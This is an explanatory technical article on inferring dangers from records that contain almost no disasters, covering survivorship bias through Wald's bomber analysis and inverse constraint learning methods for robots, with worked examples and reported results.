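# Learning what is dangerous from data that contains almost no disasters

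## What a record without disasters leaves out

Engineers, statisticians and AI developers often have to judge how dangerous something is from records in which almost nothing went badly wrong. Test cars drive for years with hardly a crash. A company can log millions of chatbot conversations and find no severe harm in any of them. Such records describe ordinary operation well, but they contain few or none of the events that safety work is meant to prevent. Several fields have developed methods for learning about those events from the data available.

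A *disaster* is an outcome that people want to prevent, such as a fatal crash or a severe harmful act by an AI system. A *hazard* is a state or action that makes a disaster likely or unavoidable. A car sliding on ice towards a busy crossing is in a hazardous state even before it hits anything. A *near miss* is an event that could have become a disaster under slightly different conditions, such as the car sliding through the crossing and happening to miss everyone. *Survivorship bias* is the error that arises when cases are missing from the data because they ended badly.

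### Wald's bombers

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician, belonged to the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that answered technical questions for the American military. One question was how vulnerable each part of a warplane was, but the damage data came only from planes that had flown home.

Suppose 100 planes take a single hit in the engine and another 100 take a single hit in the fuselage. Only 40 of the planes hit in the engine return, compared with 95 of those hit in the fuselage. A mechanic who counts holes in the returning planes finds 40 in engines and 95 in fuselages, so engines seem to take only about 30% of the hits when they took half. Armour placed where most of the holes are would go to the fuselage, even though a fuselage hit brings down only 5% of planes and an engine hit brings down 60%.

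Wald worked out how to correct for this in eight memoranda from around 1943, which appeared in print only decades later, as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). The method has two steps. The first estimates how dangerous a hit is on average, wherever it lands. Let a₀ be the share of all planes sent out that return without a hit, a₁ the share that return with one hit, and so on, and suppose that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. Then only a fraction q² of the planes that took two hits come back, so the share that took two hits in the first place must be a₂/q². Adding up these reconstructed shares has to give the share of planes that took any hit at all:

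a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

The air force has records of everything here except q, including how many planes it sent. The equation also assumes that enemy fire, rather than engine trouble or an empty tank, downed every lost plane. In one of Wald's hypothetical examples, 400 planes attack and 359 return: 240 without damage, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Solving the equation gives q = 0.85.

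The second step divides the plane into parts and finds the chance of surviving a hit to each one. Wald divided each part's share of the holes on returning planes by its share of all the enemy's hits, then multiplied the result by q. In the example, each part's share of all hits equals its share of the plane's surface.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
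|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 0.02 |

The core of the popular story holds up, but nobody has documented the confrontation in which the generals want to armour the parts with the most holes and Wald stops them just in time. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence and found very little beyond the memoranda and some brief remarks by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group. Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald assumed an even spread of hits "on good evidence". Casselman also writes that Wald offered no advice on how to use the results. That goes slightly too far, since the last memorandum ends with the comment that they can guide the placing of armour.

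The familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots came later still. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a web conference speaker who put fictitious dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005. Technical papers now repeat the legend as history. Thimmisetty, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), for example, print a version of the picture in *Log2NS* and report that Wald recommended reinforcing the areas without dots. According to CNA, the research organisation that published the memoranda, analysts did apply Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

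### The selection formula

Wald's correction is one case of a general rule. Write x for a situation or an action, such as a hit in the engine or a left turn across traffic. Then

P(x given recorded) ∝ P(x) × P(survival given x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and "survival" stands for whatever a case has to come through in order to enter the record. In the made-up example, engine hits have weight 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and fuselage hits 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Rescaled to add up to one, these become the 30% and 70% that the mechanic counted. The rule has nothing specifically to do with death or damage. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) states it for any quantity that observers see only with some probability, and one of its examples is the scientific literature, where studies with striking results stand a better chance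 of publication.

We can estimate only the product on the right-hand side from a record. If x is rare in the record, it may seldom happen, or it may happen often but few cases reach the record. In Wald's extreme case, a plane has two areas, and every hole on the returning planes is in area one. Either no bullet ever strikes area two, or every plane struck there goes down. More returning planes would not help to decide between the two, because in both cases none of them would have a hole in area two.

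Knowing how many cases are missing helps, but it isn't enough to work out what those cases were like. Heckman (2023), in *Definition of Samples*, calls a sample "censored" when the analyst knows how many cases fell outside it and "truncated" when the analyst doesn't, and notes that infinitely many populations fit the same truncated sample. Wald's data were censored, since he knew how many planes were lost (65 in the made-up example). Yet if only 40 planes had been hit in the engine and all had returned, while 160 had been hit in the fuselage and 65 of those had crashed, the record would show the same 40 engine holes, 95 fuselage holes and 65 losses, but the fuselage would be the part to armour.

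The premise that hits fall equally on both parts rules this reading out, but data from the returning planes cannot establish that premise. Wald stated that the distribution of hits had to come from the known dispersion of the guns or from an experiment with dummy bullets. The answer is also sensitive to this distribution. If German gunners in the tabulated example had put only 19% of their hits into the engines, instead of the 27% that the surface area implies, the calculated chance of surviving an engine hit would be 0.85, exactly the average for the whole plane.

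Without the premise, the data still give bounds. If all 65 losses came from engine hits, the survival rate for an engine hit is 40 out of 105, or 0.38. If they all came from fuselage hits, the rate for a fuselage hit is 95 out of 160, or 0.59. The true rate is therefore between 0.38 and 1 for the engine and between 0.59 and 1 for the fuselage. These ranges overlap, so the record is not enough to rank the two parts. Wald used the same worst-case reasoning in the seventh memorandum, for cases where the analyst does not know how hits are distributed. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, interprets it as an early form of what economists now call partial identification, reporting the range of answers that the data allow when they do not allow a single one.

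The ambiguity is just as bad when x is a quantity and every value has some chance of being recorded. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) constructs two populations of scores between 0 and 1. In the first, scores are spread evenly and every case enters the record. In the second, high scores are more common, but a case's chance of entering the record falls as its score rises, by just enough to make the two records identical. In the paper's example, 10% of scores are above 0.9 in the first population and about 18% in the second. If the scores measured the severity of accidents, an analyst could misjudge how common the worst ones are by a factor of nearly two and see no sign of the error in the data.

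Someone who knows the survival rates can correct the record simply by counting each recorded case as several. A plane that returns with an engine hit stands for 1/0.40 = 2.5 planes, so the 40 that returned represent all 100 that were hit. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about safety models for drug discovery, describes where this reweighting fails. As the chance of entering the record nears zero, the weights become unstable because a single lucky case may have to stand for thousands. When the chance is zero, as it usually is for disasters, there are no recorded cases to reweight, and recovering the missing ones takes assumptions or evidence from outside the archive.

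Even correct estimates of both factors can go out of date. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data and the setting where people apply its lessons, either in how often situations arise or in what follows from them. Wald pointed out that the angle of attack and the enemy's choice of guns vary from one combat to the next, so predicting future losses means working out how survival depends on each. Suppose that in the made-up example enemy fighters change their approach and three quarters of their hits now land on engines. Losses among planes that take a hit rise from about 33% to 46%, even though neither part has become weaker.

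### Why the disasters are missing

A blank in the record calls for a different response depending on what produced it, and there are at least four possibilities.

A record may lack disasters because experts avoided the danger. If a harbour pilot steers around the same sandbank on every trip, the log contains no groundings there and no attempts to cross it. In the formula, P(x) is then close to zero because someone competent chose to stay away, and that choice is evidence of danger. Inverse constraint learning, a family of methods for inferring the rules an expert obeyed from recorded behaviour and a known reward, starts from this idea.

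A disaster may also be missing from the record because someone intervened in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that in the usual collections of driving data, drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. A system that learns from such logs gets examples of dangerous situations that ended safely, but not of what would have happened if nobody had braked.

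There may also have been too few trials. In 2008 the U.S. Geological Survey published probabilities for large earthquakes in California over the following thirty years, and much of that period is still to come. This kind of gap can make the world look more dangerous than it is. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, notes that the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of anything above 6.7. Someone who scores the forecasts now, on the earthquakes that have already happened, will find them too low. But that test leaves out the earthquakes that the forecasters expected and that haven't happened yet, so a fair test has to wait until 2038.

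Finally, the disaster may destroy the record or lead someone to suppress it. Wald's lost bombers are an example of destruction, and so are old skulls. *On Weighted Distributions and Applications* (2020) explains that a large skull is more likely to break in the ground or during recovery, so a collection of intact skulls over-represents small heads. Suppression is often just routine data cleaning. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for training robots, reports that researchers frequently discard failed and nearly failed runs or label them only coarsely. The most extreme disaster would kill the people who keep the records, which makes its probability especially hard to estimate from a history without it.

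Several of these can affect the same dataset. A log of test drives reflects careful drivers, alert safety operators and a limited number of kilometres, and analysts can seldom tell from the log alone how much each contributed.

### What can fill the gap

Since the record cannot separate the two factors, something else has to. The candidates differ in what they ask people to believe.

Knowing people's goals can help identify dangers that the record leaves out. If a harbour pilot wants to reach the dock quickly but takes a twenty-minute detour, something on the direct route was presumably worth avoiding. This inference depends on being right about what the pilot wanted, because a pilot who took the detour for the view would leave the same track.

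Known dynamics can supply information missing from the record without an expert. The physics of braking can show that a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall, even if no such crash has ever been reported. Written rules can do the same for software. Thimmisetty and colleagues combined a firewall's traffic logs, which cover only the traffic that arrived, with a formal model built from the firewall's configuration. Their system can then check whether the rules would let through a kind of traffic that isn't in the logs. They assume that the model captures all of the firewall's rules.

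When nobody can write down the mechanism behind a disaster, it may still be possible to estimate the disaster's probability if the distribution has a regular *tail*, the part that holds its rarest and most extreme values. For example, if higher floods become rarer along a smooth curve, the curve gives a probability for a flood higher than any on record. This works only if nothing new, such as a dam giving way, begins to happen beyond the largest event observed.

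A causal model of accidents lets researchers use frequent near misses to learn about rare disasters. The model specifies what would have had to go differently for a near miss to become a disaster, and how likely that was. Counting near misses will not reveal disasters that come about in some other way.

The remaining option is to produce the missing cases by provoking failures under controlled conditions or simulating them. Wald's dummy bullets were a modest example, since firing them would show where hits land without losing a plane. A deliberate trial can settle whether a failure is missing from the record because nobody had tried what would cause it, but only for failures that somebody thought to test.

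## Inferring dangers from what experts avoid

Inverse constraint learning turns the reasoning about the harbour pilot's detour into algorithms. If an expert passed up a more rewarding route, something on it is probably forbidden. The algorithms take the reward and a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by an expert who completed a task safely. From these they infer a *constraint*, a rule that forbids some states or actions whatever the reward for them, without needing any accidents in the data.

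### A shortcut that nobody takes

Suppose a warehouse floor has two rows of five cells, and an experienced worker has to push a cart from A1 to E1. The cart can move up, down, left or right, and the worker wants to use as few moves as possible. Going straight along row 1 would take four moves, but the worker goes up to row 2, along it and back down, which takes six.

| Row | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
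| 2 | crossed | crossed | crossed | crossed | crossed |
| 1 | start | ? | ? | ? | goal |

The seven cells on the worker's route must be safe. If B1, C1 and D1 were all safe too, the worker would have wasted two moves, so at least one of them is forbidden. That leaves seven possibilities: any one of the three cells, any two, or all three.

Now the same worker takes a cart from A1 to C1, straight through B1. This rules out B1 and C1, so the forbidden cell must be D1. Nobody in the record has entered D1, and nothing in the record indicates what is wrong there.

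A second trip along row 2 would have added nothing. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), one of the few works to let the learner pick the task, describes an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the warehouse, requesting a trip from A1 to C1 is a good choice because any response, including a refusal to go, narrows the possibilities.

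The worker, like the pilot, may have taken the detour for a reason other than danger. Row 1 may be bumpy, or the worker may not know that the shortcut exists. The method can also find only dangers on routes that an expert would otherwise take. If there were a third row, a forbidden cell in it would not change the record, since no efficient route between these points goes there. And a disaster might not happen at D1 itself, because experts also avoid places from which they could no longer prevent one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) develops this point.

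### Generating the cheaper routes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) automates the argument about the shortcut. It assumes that the expert minimises a known cost, such as path length. Any lower-cost path with the same start and goal that obeys the known physics must then break the unknown constraint.

On a small grid, a computer can list all such paths. A car or a drone has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a technique called hit-and-run. It starts from one path that is more efficient than the expert's, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it physically possible and more efficient than the expert's, and repeats. After enough rounds, the samples spread evenly over the whole set of such paths.

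The next step divides the space into cells and gives each cell a 0 for safe or a 1 for unsafe, subject to two conditions:

sum over the cells on a demonstration = 0

sum over the cells on a cheaper path ≥ 1

Many assignments usually satisfy both. The algorithm therefore sets one cell at a time to 0 and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell is guaranteed to be unsafe. In the warehouse, no cell is guaranteed to be unsafe after the first trip, but D1 is after the second.

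A long unsafe path is weak evidence of where the danger lies, since any of its cells could be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short stretches of a demonstration and leave the rest unchanged. If the new path differs from the expert's at only one point and scores better on the expert's objective, that point must be unsafe.

They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Using only the fact that the cells visited in four demonstrations were safe, the learner reduced these to 256. Adding the more efficient paths that the demonstrator had avoided reduced them to three. More demonstrations would not have identified the correct set, because two cells remained in doubt and no demonstration has a more efficient alternative that goes through only one of them.

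More generally, Chou and colleagues proved that a learner can be certain only about the outer layer of an unsafe region, and that this layer is no thicker than the distance covered in one step. A path into the middle of an obstacle has to cross its edge first, and the edge is enough to explain why the path is unsafe. The learner therefore cannot tell from demonstrations whether an obstacle is solid or hollow, although the outer layer is often all that matters for planning a route.

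Imperfect experts weaken the inference by an amount that is easy to calculate. If the worker's six-move route may be up to 20% longer than necessary, the best permitted route takes at least 6/1.2 = 5 moves, so the four-move shortcut must still be unsafe. If the allowance is 50%, the bound drops to 6/1.5 = 4 moves and the shortcut may be safe. Chou and colleagues faced this problem when people steered a simulated car. They treated paths with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability of danger to zero as the cost approached the human's. The resulting map of the obstacle had the largest error of all their experiments.

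### Choosing the most probable constraint

When several unsafe sets fit the demonstrations, it helps to know which is most likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by assuming that the expert usually, but not always, picks a good route. The probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and β measures how strongly the expert favours better routes. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Forbidding a cell removes every route through it from Z, so the remaining routes become more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

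Suppose each move in the warehouse has a reward of −1 and β is 1. Among routes of at most six moves that never enter a cell twice, one takes four moves and ten take six.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the worker's first trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6% |
| C1 alone | 4 | 25% |
| B1 alone, or D1 alone | 3 | 33% |
| B1, C1 and D1 | 1 | 100% |

As the last row shows, the main danger of this approach is that forbidding everything the expert did not do always makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Scobee and Sastry avoid forbidding too much by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability. They stop when another constraint would barely bring the predicted routes closer to the observed ones.

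The stopping rule doesn't help much with a single demonstration. At the threshold Scobee and Sastry recommend, the procedure would forbid both B1 and D1 in the warehouse, because it predicts the observed route with certainty only when both are forbidden. Their tests show the same pattern, with the share of false constraints falling as demonstrations accumulate.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm with sixteen volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm divided the floor into cells one foot square. The researchers first used recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle to estimate what reward people pursue when they walk. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three empty cells as obstructed. In a simulated grid, it missed a real constraint on diagonal moves up and to the left,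 because walkers heading for the bottom-right corner had almost no use for such moves.

The algorithm can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one careless worker pushes a cart through D1 without an accident, the algorithm treats D1 as safe. This is itself a survivorship problem, because a crossing is more likely to end up among the demonstrations if it ends safely.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

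Nobody can list all the cells for a robot with many joints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers replaced the list with neural networks that assign a cost to any state and action. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) train such a network through a game between two optimisation procedures, a "policy player" and a "constraint player", where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

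Write J(π, r) for the total reward that a policy π can expect, J(π, c) for its expected total cost under a constraint c, and π_E for the expert's policy. The game has two nested objectives:

- Inner: given c, find the policy π with the highest J(π, r) such that J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c).
- Outer: choose the c with the largest gap J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over the policies found so far.

The inner objective asks for as much reward as possible at no more than the expert's cost. In practice, the algorithm puts a price λ on the cost and trains the policy on r − λc, raising the price when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. The outer objective looks for a constraint that the learned policies break and the expert respects. Combined, they give

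max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

In the warehouse, the first policy takes the shortcut because nothing forbids it yet. The constraint player then penalizes B1, C1 and D1, the cells that the policy uses and the worker doesn't. The next policy takes the detour, as the worker does, so any constraint would penalize them equally. The policy is now safe, but the learned constraints may also forbid two harmless cells.

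Common training methods make this worse by rewarding a policy for some randomness, so it occasionally visits every reachable state. The constraint player can then widen the gap by forbidding states the expert never visited, and the game drifts towards forbidding everything outside the demonstrations. Some researchers deliberately choose how much of this caution to allow. For example, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try to balance it against reward in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*.

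Kim and colleagues address this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. Each task has its own reward, expert and policy, but the constraint player must choose a single c that every expert satisfies. Once another worker has pushed a cart through B1 on the way to C1, the player can no longer forbid B1, though it can still forbid D1. Demonstrations of one task can thus show that a place is allowed when another task leaves this in doubt.

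The effect was clear in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals. The robot could pass through walls but was penalized for doing so. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks, but neither averaging their outputs nor taking the maximum worked. One network trained on all ten tasks together recovered the approximate layout.

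Several tasks are usually not enough to identify a constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues' condition for a unique answer requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which could mean forty for the ten-cell warehouse with four possible moves. They consider this too much to require, so they settle for a policy that is at least as safe and as rewarding as the expert's. Their guarantee for this weaker goal does not require an optimal expert. When they added random noise to the expert's actions in a single-task test, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learned policy still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

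Kim and colleagues also report much better results than with Chou and colleagues' approach. For a limit on a robot's position, the error in the learned constraint was 0.000, against 0.311 for the older approach. However, they compared against a modified version of the older algorithm. Uniform sampling is impractical for paths with over a thousand steps, so they replaced it with a search over policies and replaced the exact solver with a regression.

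A practical drawback of the game is that the policy player needs somewhere to practise. Without a good simulator, its early attempts may break the constraint the demonstrations are supposed to reveal.

### What must be true of the best permitted path

Another method is to examine the demonstration itself. If the expert is already doing as well as the rules allow, and a small change to the expert's path would raise the reward, some rule must forbid that change. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions make this precise.

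Each constraint has a weight at each moment, which measures how much reward the expert would gain from relaxing that constraint slightly, so it cannot be negative. The weight is zero where the path stays clear of the limit, because moving a limit that the expert isn't touching brings no gain. The path must obey all the constraints, and the weighted constraints must exactly cancel any reward that a small change to the path would bring.

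Let xₜ be the state at time t, uₜ the action and r the reward. The function c is positive where something is forbidden, and f gives the next state. The conditions are

c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0,  λₜ ≥ 0,  λₜ · c(xₜ, uₜ) = 0

∇[ −Σ r(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ λₜ c(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ νₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)) ] = 0

The λₜ are the weights on the unknown constraint, and the νₜ are the weights on the laws of motion, so that physically impossible changes don't count as missed opportunities. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to every state and action on the path.

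A driver on an empty road can reveal the speed limit without ever breaking it. Suppose the driver's reward is the speed v, the unknown limit is L, and the driver stays at 50 km/h. The constraint is v − L ≤ 0. If we ignore the laws of motion, the stationarity condition is −1 + λ = 0, so λ = 1. Since λ(v − L) must equal zero and λ is not zero, v − L must be zero, so the limit is 50 km/h.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, used these conditions to avoid sampling unsafe paths. The expert's path also no longer has to be better than every possible path, only better than similar ones. They applied the method to a simulated seven-joint robot arm and to a quadrotor. But the analyst still has to supply equations for how the system moves and a family of shapes for the unsafe region, such as combinations of boxes.

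### Counterfactual KKT

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) drops both requirements. Its method, Counterfactual KKT, learns the laws of motion from the demonstrations and represents the constraint with a neural network.

First, one network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. It trains only on the expert's data, all of which is safe.

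A second network then learns the constraint. Training on the expert's data penalises it for departing from the KKT conditions: for classifying a demonstrated step as forbidden, for giving weight to a constraint when the expert is not at its boundary, and for failing to explain why the expert passed up available reward. A further penalty for rating the demonstrated steps as extremely safe keeps the boundary close to them. Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions to one step at a time. When they applied them to whole paths, training broke down numerically on two robot tasks and ruined performance on the others.

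These penalties concern only places where the expert has been. To learn about other places, the method generates *counterfactuals*, imagined variations on what the expert did. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions and uses the learned laws of motion to predict the result. It does this 64 times for each stretch and gives each variation a score:

J = r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}) + γᴴ V(x_H)

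Here H is 24 and the per-step discount γ is 0.99. V(x_H) is the most reward still obtainable from the final state without breaking the constraint. Without this term, a variation could score well by collecting reward early, even if it ended in a bad position. The method keeps only variations that score higher than the expert's actions under the same model, and trains the constraint network to rate them as forbidden.

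The justification is a short lemma. If the expert's path is the best permitted one and the laws of motion and V are exact, then a variation that scores higher than the expert must break the constraint at some step. If it obeyed the constraint throughout, someone could follow it for 24 steps and then continue in the best permitted way. The whole path would be permitted and better than the expert's, which contradicts the first assumption. If there is no permitted way to continue, V is minus infinity, so the variation could not have scored higher.

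The warehouse example shows why V must be accurate. Suppose a variation on the first trip takes the cart from A1 through B1 to C1. Because D1 is forbidden, the cart needs at least four more moves to reach the goal. That makes six in total, which is no better than the worker's route, so an exact V correctly gives no reason to suspect B1 or C1. But the method has to estimate V from the rewards that experts later collected, and the worker never visited C1 on the first trip. If the estimate puts the goal only two moves from C1, the variation appears better than the worker's route, and training wrongly marks B1 and C1 as dangerous.

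### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues first tested cases where the constraint's form is known except for a number. These tests used the learned laws of motion and the KKT conditions, without counterfactuals. From one demonstration, the method estimated a simulated robot's position limit as −2.98, when the true value was −3. For another robot with the same limit, the estimate was much less accurate, at −2.05.

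Zhang and colleagues next tested the methods on four mazes with unknown obstacles. They scored each method by dividing the area that the predicted and true unsafe regions share by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707. The main baseline, ICSDICE, which learns constraints from a fixed dataset of expert and less careful behaviour, averaged 0.425, even though it also received 7,000 transitions (each a state, an action and the state that follows) that could include violations. For every method, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest danger scores as unsafe. The comparison therefore shows which method locates danger better, but not whether either can estimate how much of the maze is dangerous.

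The hardest tests were five simulated walking and running tasks, each with a hidden rule. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the trained robots broke the rule.

| Robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
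| Half-cheetah | Limit on position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

That is a reduction of between 34.6% and 96.8%. All methods had 50,000 expert transitions, and the baselines received another 200,000 suboptimal ones for learning. Counterfactual KKT inferred the constraint without the suboptimal transitions, then used them to train the robots after filtering out those that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. So its constraints came from safe data alone, but the behaviour in the table also depended on the filtered suboptimal data. ICSDICE may also not be a very strong baseline, since Liu and colleagues note that it is unstable and sensitive to its settings and to the mix of data.

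Zhang and colleagues also checked whether variations that beat the expert were unsafe. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of them broke the true rule at some point. This supports the lemma's use in practice, though some of these rules are easy to break. On the walker task, 97% of the states in the selected variations were forbidden, but so were about 74% of the states in the ordinary suboptimal data.

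Both halves of the method were necessary. With counterfactuals alone, the network rejected every transition in the suboptimal data on all five tasks, including the safe ones. With the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive on four of the five. For the ant with a speed limit, 77% of the suboptimal transitions were permissible. The network accepted 99% of all the suboptimal transitions with the KKT conditions alone and 68% with the full method.

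### Where Counterfactual KKT can fail

The method needs a reward function that is known and smooth enough to differentiate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a learned approximation, violations on the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps per 1,000. Training the approximation to match the true reward's rate of change as well as its value reduced violations to 67.0, but this training requires the true reward, which someone who has only recordings of human drivers does not have.

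The expert also has to be close to optimal. If a driver brakes too early out of habit, a variation that brakes later will earn more reward and so look forbidden, even if it is safe. The maze tests used a shortest-path algorithm as the expert, so they don't show how well the method would work with human experts. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the whole field, where most tests take place in simulation.

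Finally, the learned laws of motion have to be accurate away from the demonstrations, where there was no data to train them. In the robot tests, the noise pushed most of the altered actions to the limits of what the robot could do, so the model often had to predict the results of behaviour quite unlike the expert's. If it overestimates what a harmless action would gain, training marks that action as forbidden. If it underestimates the gain from a dangerous shortcut, no variation beats the expert there, and the counterfactuals provide no evidence of the danger.

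## What an inferred constraint describes and where it transfers

A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still going that fast 10 metres from the wall, it is undamaged but a crash is unavoidable. Careful drivers never get into that position, so their demonstrations contain neither the position nor the crash. A learner with only these demonstrations cannot tell which of them the drivers were trying to avoid.

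The *failure set* contains the states in which the disaster has already happened, such as the car touching the wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which a given system can no longer be guaranteed to avoid the failure set. It includes the failure set and every state in which the car is too close to the wall to stop, which at speed v means any distance below v²/16 metres. A truck that brakes half as hard has a larger tube for the same wall.

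Qadri, Swamy and colleagues show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning at best recovers the tube. This matters a great deal when the constraint is used on a machine other than the one that produced the demonstrations, and little otherwise.

### Why the demonstrations fit both

The argument begins with a lemma about two experts who want the same reward, one who must avoid only the failure set and one who must avoid the whole tube. Avoiding the tube also means avoiding the failure set, which lies inside it. The expert who must avoid only the failure set still stays out of the tube, because every path from there could end in failure. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, and the same policy is best for both.

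The same reasoning applies to any set between the two. A rule that forbade being within 10 metres of the wall at 20 metres per second, but allowed 15, would produce the same driving.

The lemma assumes that experts plan for the worst conditions. The definition of the tube allows for disturbances such as wind or ice, so some states in it lead to a crash only in bad conditions. A driver who counts on a dry road can pass through those states without crashing, and the trip looks like any other safe demonstration.

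The main theorem describes one round of the constraint-learning game under ideal conditions:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy to earn reward, with the usual bonus for randomness, so the policy visits every state at least occasionally.
2. The expert has the same bonus but obeys the true constraint, and so visits every state outside the tube and none inside it.
3. A classifier learns to distinguish the learner's visits from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

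c(s) = log(learner's share of visits to s / expert's share of visits to s)

If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite, and the tube is exactly the set of states with infinite scores.

Finding the tube depends almost entirely on the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. If it holds, anyone could find the tube by listing the states the expert never visited, without knowing the reward, because no safe state would be missing just because nobody tried it. Qadri and colleagues accept that a single expert is unlikely to satisfy this assumption in practice. With several tasks, the demonstrations only need to cover the safe states together, provided that all the tasks share the same constraint and dynamics.

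Not every method infers the tube. Chou and colleagues' method marks a cell as guaranteed unsafe only when every constraint that fits the data forbids it. The failure set is one of those constraints, so on a suitable grid, a state in the tube but outside the failure set is never marked as guaranteed unsafe.

### A test with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. They trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The learner received the demonstrations but not the obstacle's position.

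The car came in two versions, both with a basic speed of 0.6 and the same limits on how fast they could turn. The agile version could change that speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the less agile one by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to overcome a head-on push. The less agile car could reverse at only 0.1, so the same push might carry it into the obstacle unless it had room to turn away.

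For comparison, the researchers computed each car's true tube numerically on a grid of eight million states. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car's demonstrations resembled that car's tube. They attributed the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered. More tasks would have helped, but each one required training a full policy.

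The match is only approximate and comes from one simple system. The network's scores could range only from −1 to 1, so it could not produce the theorem's infinite scores. Qadri and colleagues counted states with scores above 0.6 as unsafe, and the learned boundary depends partly on that threshold.

Earlier work had missed the difference because it often used agile systems. If a robot can stop or turn away almost instantly, its tube is nearly identical to the failure set. The warehouse cart from the previous section can stop in any cell, so the tube around a hole in D1 is just D1. But if D1 is the top of a ramp that ends at an open loading dock, workers may avoid it because a cart there would roll down the ramp and over the edge. Their record would then be the same as if D1 were a hole.

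### Giving the constraint to another machine

Suppose the truck needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a very agile robot can stop at once. The table shows what happens when one machine uses a constraint learned from another.

| Learned from | Used by | Braking distance needed | Braking distance under the borrowed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile robot | Truck | 50 m | 50 m, with a new tube |
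| Car | Truck | 50 m | 50 m, with a new tube |
| Truck | Car | 25 m | 50 m |

"With a new tube" means that the planner treats the borrowed constraint as a failure set and computes the states from which the truck could no longer avoid it. Without this step, the truck would check only whether its current state was forbidden. Following the car's constraint, it would not brake until it was 25 metres from the wall, and it would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second.

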